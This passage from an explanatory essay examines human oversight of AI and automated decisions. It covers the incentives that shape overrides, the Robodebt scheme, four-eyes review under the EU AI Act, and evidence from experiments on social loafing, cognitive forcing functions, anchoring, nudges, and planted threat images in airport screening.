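Suppose the paperwork takes an overseer 2 hours, and she loses 10 hours if she is blamed for a mistaken override or a wrong acceptance. Suppose also that managers notice every mistaken override but trace only one wrong acceptance in 20. Her expected loss from a wrong acceptance, s, is then 10/20, or 0.5 hours.

| Conditions | How sure she must be before she overrides |
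|---|---|
| As described | She never overrides, even when certain |
| Paperwork cut to 12 minutes, no blame for honest mistakes | 40% |
| Original paperwork and blame, but half of wrong acceptances traced | 80% |
| Both changes | 4% |

In the first row, she accepts an output she knows is wrong because correcting it takes 2 hours and ignoring it loses her half an hour on average. In the last row, she rejects anything slightly doubtful and delays many correct decisions. An employer therefore can't simply make overriding as easy as possible. It has to consider how each kind of mistake harms the people affected, which the reviewer's calculation leaves out. Most reviewers do care about those people, and some, like Taylor, object even when it harms them, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on their doing so.

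### Power, independence and appeals

Reviewers need protected authority to override a system's decisions, whether or not Milgram's findings hold up. Without that authority they can't correct an error, and if they expect to be punished for using it, they have a reason not to. The authority has to cover the rule as well as the individual case, because Robodebt's main fault was in the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff and better ways for them to give feedback. None of its 57 recommendations would let a frontline officer halt a type of notice she believes is unlawful.

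The conflict of interest is reason enough to separate overseers from the people who profit from a decision, so this safeguard also doesn't depend on a classic experiment. The Joint Research Centre's results add some support for it. But separation did not protect Robodebt's victims, even though the lawyers who first objected worked for a different department and the Ombudsman was independent of both departments. Independent overseers also need access to the facts, so Holmes recommended that the law require departments to help the Ombudsman with his investigations.

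Appeals let the affected person challenge a decision even when every official has approved it. But that person has to understand the decision, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. An agency can also settle the appeals it loses and keep making the same mistake. Holmes recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level decisions on social security, and that the agency bring such decisions to senior officials' attention. An agency could go further and suspend a type of automated decision once appeals have overturned a set share of those decisions, until someone outside the responsible team has examined the rule.

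## A second reviewer and the four-eyes principle

One reviewer may miss an error or be afraid to reject it, so some organisations follow the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to check a decision before it takes effect. How much the second person adds depends on how independently the two work, and psychologists have long suspected that people try less hard when they share a task.

### Matches that need two people

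Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies the four-eyes principle to remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces on CCTV with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's examples exclude a camera that checks faces at a stadium entrance, because people actively step in front of it.

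The requirement applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's text includes a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate. Some police forces may therefore never have to do this check, although a false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

Two studies give good reason not to rely on one person to compare faces. In 2014 David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers, who accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Dowsett and Burton found in 2015 that pairs matched unfamiliar faces more accurately than individuals.

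But neither the article nor Recital 73 of the Act says whether "separately" allows the second person to see the first person's answer. The recital suggests that it could be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically.

The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle more widely, for many kinds of critical decisions, and describes two versions. In the sequential version, a second operator confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In the parallel version, both decide at the same time without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS suggests the sequential version where there is time to deliberate and the parallel version for fast, safety-critical work. But the main difference is whether the second reviewer knows what the first one decided, rather than speed, because a second reviewer can work a day later and still not know.

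### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. The share that both miss depends on whether the second one's work is affected by the first one's:

- independent reviewers: 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%
- a second reviewer who relaxes, and misses half of what the first one missed: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

Out of every 100 errors, the second reviewer in one case catches 16 that the first one missed, and in the other only 10, for the same salary.

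Even reviewers who never communicate are not fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, so that each reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but the share that both miss is:

- ½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.35² = 6.25%

On the other hand, reviewers have to slack off a great deal before adding a second one becomes useless. If one good reviewer misses about 20% of errors, two independent reviewers could each miss 45% and together still miss only about 20%.

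A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, and both have to approve, the pair will reject nearly 10% of them.

### The corruption experiment that the EDPS cites

The EDPS writes that a second person helps to detect mistakes, reduces the effect of individual biases and strengthens accountability, citing a 2010 paper by Jan Schikora. The published experiment, Schikora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, studied bribery and found that adding a second official made corruption more common. It did not test whether a second person catches mistakes.

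In the experiment, 192 people in Munich played ten rounds of a game with the same partners. A player in the role of a firm could send money to an official, who could refuse it or keep three times the amount. An official who kept it could then do the firm a favour, which earned the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

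In some groups, two officials decided together. Each made a choice alone, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

| Who decided | Share of possible corrupt deals that went through |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
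| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% |

If two officials each agreed independently to a quarter of the deals, both would agree to only about 6%. But when each received the full bribe, both favoured the deal from the start in 24% of cases, about the same as the success rate with one official. In another 32%, they disagreed at first, but the honest official, who could veto the deal, let it through in nearly three quarters of those cases. More than half of the statements in the officials' messages were about how to earn more from the firm, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

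Letting the two officials try again after a disagreement and talk it over nearly doubled corruption. If their first disagreement had blocked the deal, adding the second official would probably have left corruption about the same.

This is evidence about collusion, and it is of little use for predicting how two people behave when they are honestly looking for errors. Both officials profited from the bribe, and nobody could catch them. Someone who checks face matches usually gains nothing from a false match, although two reviewers with the same target for cleared cases would both gain from approving quickly.

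Other bribery experiments are less discouraging. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put two people on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, in which bribery fell substantially when people expected a separate monitor to expose it. An organisation worried about collusion should therefore choose a second person who has no share in the gains. The EDPS's recommendation may still be right, but the EDPS should cite a different source for it.

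### Bystanders

The best-known reason to worry about shared responsibility is the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968, after newspapers reported that 38 witnesses did nothing during the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. Later researchers found that the story was largely wrong, but the experiment did not depend on it.

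Students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like one of the others having a seizure, but the voice was a recording. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

These groups had only 13 to 26 students each, but later studies have also found the effect. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues published a meta-analysis with more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

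A victim can be about as likely to get help from a group as from one person, even if each member of the group is less likely to act. If five listeners each independently have a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%, almost the same as for one listener alone. In 2019, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were there. This contradicts the popular idea that crowds just watch, but it is compatible with the bystander effect, because each person may still have been less likely to act in a larger crowd.

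The seizure experiment suggests that four extra people might add nothing to oversight. But it is a poor model of reviewing, because the students already knew that something was wrong, while a reviewer has to put in effort to find out.

### Social loafing

A reviewer's situation is closer to the one studied in research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when doing it with others. In 1979 Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. The students reached 82% of their solo loudness when they thought one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they thought five others were.

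Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing in 1993 and found an average effect of d = 0.44. Psychologists did not yet preregister studies, so publication bias may have inflated that figure. The conditions that increase loafing matter more to a designer than the average. People loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when their work duplicates someone else's, and when they expect their partner to do well. A second reviewer who checks a respected colleague's work may face all three.

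*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) shows how much the first condition can matter. In the experiment, participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count checked the system less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and having a partner became an advantage.

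Pairs can also fail because both people depend on the same machine and are likely to miss the same events. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, gave an automated aid to individuals and to two-person crews. The crews were just as likely as individuals to make errors of omission, such as missing an event the aid didn't announce, and errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In an earlier experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, people with an aid missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 events it failed to announce, while people without one missed 0.2.

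### Seeing the first inspector's marks

Many second reviews happen after the first one has finished. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether seeing the first person's results affects how thoroughly the second person inspects. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. They had to sharpen each image bit by bit with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of it they had examined.

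In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, and neither group loafed. People working alone found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but actually came from a script, which marked every E for the first three quarters of the session and none after that. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks. But they did not do significantly worse than people working alone, and pairs found about two thirds of the letters in the last quarter. They also raised fewer false alarms.

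Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of effort. The script also never marked a harmless spot, so the second inspectors could not be misled by a colleague's mistake. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people who were busy with other tasks checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when those results were hidden.

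A person who reviews an AI's output is already like a second inspector who can see what the first one marked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people look for defects on circuit boards that a robot had already inspected. These participants found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that those who followed the robot searched less attentively, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. A colleague who then signs off on a reviewer's work can rely on two earlier answers, the AI's and the reviewer's.

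### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When both nurses checked, every pair noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% when one nurse checked. Fewer noticed a wrong dose, 33% when both nurses checked and 9% when one did. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a proper second check can help.

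On hospital wards, the second check is seldom independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children. In over 90% of the required double checks, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer, for instance by saying what the dose should be. Only about 1% were independent. For drugs that required a double check, there was no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a drug that didn't require it, though they may have done this when they had more time.

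A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. Interviews that Cymek cites suggest that double-checking may fail partly because staff feel less responsible, skip the check when they are busy, and defer to senior colleagues.

### Two radiologists, or one and an AI

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Cymek's survey of the evidence includes studies in which two readers found slightly more cancers than one, a study that found no difference, and one in which extra false alarms outweighed the gain. One study compared showing the first radiologist's reading to the second with hiding it. Hiding it led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

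Researchers have since tried replacing one of the radiologists with AI, and one study suggests that the second reader does not have to be human. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, published in 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that one radiologist and an AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI first estimated their risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read only those with the highest risk, which cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the double-reading group, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Follow-up results published in 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per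 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group).

These results count against requiring two people for every case. They don't settle whether reviewers should work blind, since the MASAI radiologists could see the AI's assessment and the system still did well. They also come from a task where doctors can check the AI's accuracy against later diagnoses. Accuracy is much harder to check for decisions about benefits or job candidates.

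### When a second reviewer is worth the cost

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 matches, of which 10 are wrong, and the first reviewer catches 8. An independent second reviewer who also catches 80% will find, on average, 1.6 of the remaining 2, while one who relaxes and catches only half will find 1. If each review takes five minutes, the second review adds about 83 hours of work. That is about 52 hours per extra error caught if the second reviewer is independent, and 83 hours if they relax.

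Spending fifty hours to prevent a wrongful arrest is reasonable, but it is too long for an error that someone can reverse with a phone call. An organisation can reduce the time spent per error by choosing which cases get a second review. If the riskiest tenth of the matches contains half of the errors, giving only those a second review takes about 8 hours and catches 0.8 extra errors, or about 10 hours per error. The organisation should also compare the second review with giving the first reviewer more time.

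None of this depends on the bystander effect or social loafing. If neither existed, a second reviewer would be worth more. The findings do favour hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and evaluating each reviewer individually. There would still be a case for hiding the answer if social loafing didn't exist, because a colleague's wrong answer can mislead a reviewer who is trying hard.

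Blind review also produces evidence of how well it works. Suppose two reviewers separately find 80 real errors each, and 64 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 80% of the first one's errors. If she also found 80% of all errors, there are about 100 in total. Together they found 96, so about 4 remain. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to find (in the earlier example with easy and hard errors, it would be about 3 when the true number is 6). With sequential sign-off, an auditor who sees 99% agreement can't tell whether the first reviewer is excellent or the second isn't checking.

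Sequential sign-off lets the second reviewer explain what the first got wrong, and the first may take more care because someone will see the work. Talking can help too. Brennan (2016) points out that some of the benefit of pairs comes from combining separate answers, for example by taking the more confident person's. But teams in Brennan's counting task did better than two people working separately would have. A sensible compromise is to have both reviewers record an answer before they talk.

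For face matches under Article 14(5), this would mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer until both have committed to one. If the second reviewer gets only matches the first one accepted, she will know the first one's answer, so the organisation should mix in some the first one rejected. If the two disagree, the match should fail or go to a third person. Leaving them to talk until one gives in risks the outcome Schikora found with pairs of officials.

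## Making reviewers think before they accept the AI's answer

Two reviewers who each record an answer before they talk can't copy each other. Many designers also want to keep a single reviewer from copying an AI. Mitchell and colleagues call this "strategic friction". They suggest that the overseer could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose whether and when to see it, answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", or verify a risky step before the agent takes it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends extra clicks and disclaimers at critical points.

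Researchers call many of these interface steps cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make a person reason before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. These steps improve decisions only if people use the interruption to think, and designers usually justify their hope that people will do so with a well-known theory of how people think.

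### Fast and slow thinking

According to dual-process theory, people think in two ways: System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and takes effort. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. A moment's checking gives the right answer, 5 cents. Designers who add friction want reviewers to check an AI's answer in the same way.

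Daniel Kahneman made the theory famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In it he also presented social priming studies, including the one on walking speed, and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". Those studies have replicated very badly (see "Priming, signatures and reminders to be honest"), and after critics examined the statistics in 2017, Kahneman conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". But the claim that people often accept a first thought without checking it doesn't depend on the priming studies. For example, Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, as *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports in Communications of the ACM.

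Other parts of the theory are less secure. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind has two distinct systems, and right answers don't always come from slow thinking. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people to answer the bat-and-ball problem quickly and then again after thinking it over. Many of those who were right the second time had also been right the first time.

Making people think slowly is also hard. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems better when the text was in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them more careful. *The study that just won't die*, a blog post by Jason Collins, describes the later evidence. The combined results of sixteen replications of one experiment showed no effect, even among people with higher IQs. Many Labs 2 repeated another of the experiments, which originally had 41 participants,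 and also found no effect. An obstacle on the screen may therefore slow reviewers down without making them think any harder.

### The experiment with meals

The main evidence for using forcing functions with AI comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

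Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions with an explanation, and in one version also a note when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing functions:

- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image

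The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. It groups the two versions with explanations together and the three forcing functions together, because the designs within each group did not differ significantly.

| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
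| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people without AI did much better still, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. For the complete swap, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant change.

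Forcing functions also didn't improve accuracy across all questions, so they probably made people slightly worse when the AI was right. Each design had 12 scored questions, and the AI was wrong on three of them. The accuracy on the other nine was therefore about:

- with explanations: (12 × 56% − 3 × 8%) / 9 = 72%
- with forcing functions: (12 × 57% − 3 × 27%) / 9 = 67%

This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the 5-point gap could be chance. If the gap is real, it would matter a lot where errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, forcing functions would lead reviewers to correct about two more of those errors but get about 50 more of the good outputs wrong. An employer would accept that only if missing an error were far worse than rejecting a good answer.

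The evidence that users disliked the forcing functions is weaker than later writers often suggest. Participants rated these designs as more complex than the ones with explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people tended to do best on the AI's errors when using designs they liked and trusted less.

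Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% among the others, a drop that was not significant. They concluded that forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think and could widen the gap between the two groups. But a significant drop in one group and a nonsignificant drop in the other don't show that the drops differ. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

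### Later experiments

No one seems to have published a close replication of this experiment, though researchers have tried forcing functions on other tasks. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the influence of forcing functions as "positive" but cites only one study for that entry, and the wider evidence is less favourable.

Delays have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing people to pause over the AI's advice reduced over-reliance when they said they trusted the AI a great deal. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help people rely on it more appropriately. People with little trust in the AI probably over-relied on it less to begin with, so the mixed results may be a reason to use delays selectively rather than abandon them.

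Recording an answer first can fail in a different way when the answer is text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to write replies to employees' questions using a company document and an AI's draft, which sometimes contained invented information. Forcing functions, such as writing a reply before seeing the draft, improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other.

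*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing functions in a larger experiment with a more serious decision, in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. It found that none of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced into these judgements.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making people answer questions about an AI's plan, as a programmer might have to do before an agent starts work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. An AI supplied a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

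Users asked about assumptions over-relied on the AI significantly less than users asked the "what if" question, who had the highest rate of the four groups. This suggests that a badly chosen question may be worse than none. No other difference in over-reliance was significant. So although the researchers concluded that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, the study doesn't establish that it works better than a plain "Proceed" button.

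In the paper's appendix, an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the order of the main results. The assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for those who just clicked "Proceed". The analysis probably counted wrong answers as right ones, since it also reverses which tasks were hard. Subtracting the figures from 100% gives 67% and 48%, which would fit the main results. Even so, the appendix reports two tests of the difference between these groups, and one is significant (p = 0.002) while the other is not (p = 0.33).

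Ghosh and colleagues also write that Buçinca's team made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the team's three designs did this. An employer who asks reviewers why the AI might be wrong because of the 2021 experiment is relying on something the experiment didn't test.

The medical evidence that inspired these designs is mixed too. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' diagnoses and a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which prompted doctors to consider whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. Doctors who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases,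 compared with 3.1 for those who did not.

That trial had only 76 usable participants, less than half the number the researchers had planned for, and its result is compatible with a benefit of nearly half a case. The checklist also did not significantly slow people down, so some may have clicked through it. Doctors who tried it in separate interviews nevertheless felt that it made them more accurate and thoughtful, so reviewers' approval of a forcing function is poor evidence that it works.

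### Anchoring and recording an answer first

Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to counter anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Few findings in psychology have replicated so strongly. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 experiments, four of them on anchoring, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one, people estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after reading either that it was longer than 1,500 miles or that it was shorter than 6,000. The four anchoring effects ranged from about d = 1.2 to d = 2.4, all larger than the original study's average of 0.93. Even at 1.2, a person given the high anchor would make a higher estimate than a person given the low anchor about 80% of the time. The same project found no clear effect in its two social priming experiments.

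This is good evidence that an AI's estimate will pull a reviewer towards it. Whether recording her own answer first protects her is a separate question. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which people decided better if they saw the recommendation only after making an unassisted decision. But recording first was no better than waiting or clicking a button in their own experiment. The pathology experts in "Time pressure and insurance claims reviewed in seconds" also gave their own estimate first, then moved about halfway to the AI's. An expert who first estimates 20% tumour cells and then sees an AI's estimate of 40% would end up at:

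- 20% + 0.5 × (40% − 20%) = 30%

That would move her from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Moving halfway towards the AI's answer is sensible if the AI is as good as the expert, so designers shouldn't try to prevent it altogether. Recording an answer first ensures that the reviewer makes an independent judgement, but she can also become attached to that answer and ignore a correct suggestion.

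### Nudges in journals and in government

Extra clicks and disclaimers resemble nudges because they leave people free to carry on as before. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or significantly changing their costs. Researchers disagree sharply about how well nudges work on average.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.43 and signs of publication bias. Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the data for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. They noted that the effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero.

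Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by obtaining the full records, including unpublished trials, of two American organisations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In nudge trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to journals' preference for significant results, made worse by small samples.

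If reviewers open the source document in 60% of cases, a nudge with the average effect found in the government trials would raise that to 61.4%, or about 14 more documents per 1,000 cases. That may be worth having if the nudge costs nothing. But the trials mostly tested how people respond to things like letters and reminders, so the true figure for reviewers could be quite different. The dispute also matters less for a forcing function that nobody can skip, because a reviewer who has to type an answer will type something, though she may not think about it.

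### Whether human-AI experiments repeat old mistakes

Collins (2025) read hundreds of papers on how people use AI advice and wrote in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that the field operates as if psychology's replication crisis had never happened. He complains of weak theory, small samples, almost no preregistration and analyses that give researchers several chances to find an effect. He estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. When he emailed authors for data and materials, around 20% replied within a day, mostly from economics, management and business schools. Computer scientists usually didn't reply at all.

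These are one reader's impressions of the papers he happened to need, but studies of human-computer interaction research support much of what he describes. Kasper Hornbæk and colleagues (2014) examined 891 studies and found that about 3% tried to replicate an earlier result. Chat Wacharamanotham and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers who had published at CHI, the field's main conference, and found that sharing data and materials was uncommon. A third of those surveyed replied, and researchers who share may have been more likely to reply.

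Collins also says he sees no improvement over time. But Kavous Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2023) found some when they compared 118 CHI papers from 2017 with 127 from 2022. The later papers did better on 18 of 45 criteria for ethics, openness and transparency, but not on the rest. All three surveys cover the whole field, so they don't give separate rates for experiments with AI.

There are also clear exceptions. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, preregistered two of their three experiments, explained their sample sizes and published their data. They found that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer, and they replicated this result with new participants. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*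 (2026) reports that a preregistered prediction failed. The researchers had expected paying people for correct answers to change how much AI advice discouraged them from admitting ignorance, but it made no significant difference. Vicente and Matute's third experiment on warnings was also preregistered, and its result was less favourable to warnings than those of their earlier experiments.

Collins expects few replications because rebuilding another team's AI system costs too much. Cost is less of an obstacle for simple studies. FORRT's *AI-Mediated Communication*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a student project that repeated a 2019 CHI study of trust in Airbnb hosts whose profiles seemed to come from an AI. The results were mixed. The meal experiment would also be cheap to repeat, since its AI was only a list of prepared answers.

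Some of his criticisms apply to the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues report no preregistration. They tested nine designs and reported six, describing the other three as exploratory, and they measured performance in several ways. They also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. That rule is reasonable, but readers would trust it more if the team had published it in advance. The rise in correct answers when the AI was wrong is large enough that these choices probably don't explain all of it. The smaller differences, such as the one between people with high and low need for cognition, deserve much less confidence. Public data would let outsiders quickly check whether the figures in the appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper were reversed.

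### The essay-writing study

A small study can influence design before anyone has repeated it. In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT posted a study of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, while an EEG recorded their brain activity through scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain coordinate their activity. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The evidence that the effect lasts after people stop using AI therefore comes from the nine people who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided.

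Mitchell and colleagues first cite the study cautiously, writing that the cognitive downside of AI "may be measurable". Later, answering the objection that such effects are overstated, they cite it as evidence consistent with people's own reports of mental decline. The study is too weak to support this second use. Lower connectivity while a machine does part of the writing may just mean that the person has less to do, just as leg muscles work less on an escalator. It doesn't show that the person has become worse at writing, let alone at checking an AI agent's commands.

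A 2025 study of Polish doctors is closer to the question because it measured a skill they need for overseeing the AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months could explain the fall, and nobody has replicated this study either.

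Mitchell and colleagues' advice that overseers should regularly work without AI would still hold if the EEG result proved false. It is based on the idea that unused skills fade, and there are better ways to test that than measuring brain activity.

### Which friction is worth the time

A compulsory wait depends most heavily on the psychology, since its only purpose is to make people think. If they don't use the wait to think, the time is wasted, and a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 outputs adds up to more than eight hours.

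Recording an answer before seeing the AI's takes longer, but it has a second justification that doesn't depend on anchoring or dual-process theory. An employer can use the recorded answers to see how often a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and whether her unaided judgement is getting worse. Requiring her to verify a risky step, such as checking which database a command will delete, also makes sense whether or not dual-process theory is right, provided she can get the information from somewhere other than the AI.

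Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the decision. This would save time and might keep people from getting used to them ("Decision fatigue and approval prompts for AI agents"). Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether a question still makes people think after three months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI assistant. One of the tutors' main complaints was that the work was repetitive. Faas and colleagues list forcing functions among the ways to make oversight more stimulating, but answering the same question on every conversation could just as easily make it duller.

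Designers can also make the AI's answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the payslip that the AI used might therefore help a benefits officer more than a 30-second wait would.

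## Planted errors in airport screening

An employer can test whether reviewers check an AI's answers by planting wrong ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test screeners, the security officers who search X-ray images of luggage, in this way. The test measures the employer's own reviewers at work, so the employer has less need to assume that a laboratory finding about other people applies to them.

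### How threat image projection works

Screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in bags that almost never contain any. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

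A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the software planted it, a message appears at once and she inspects the bag again with the threat removed. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. She also gets a message when she misses a planted threat. Her score is the share of planted threats she catches. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

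### What the scores measure

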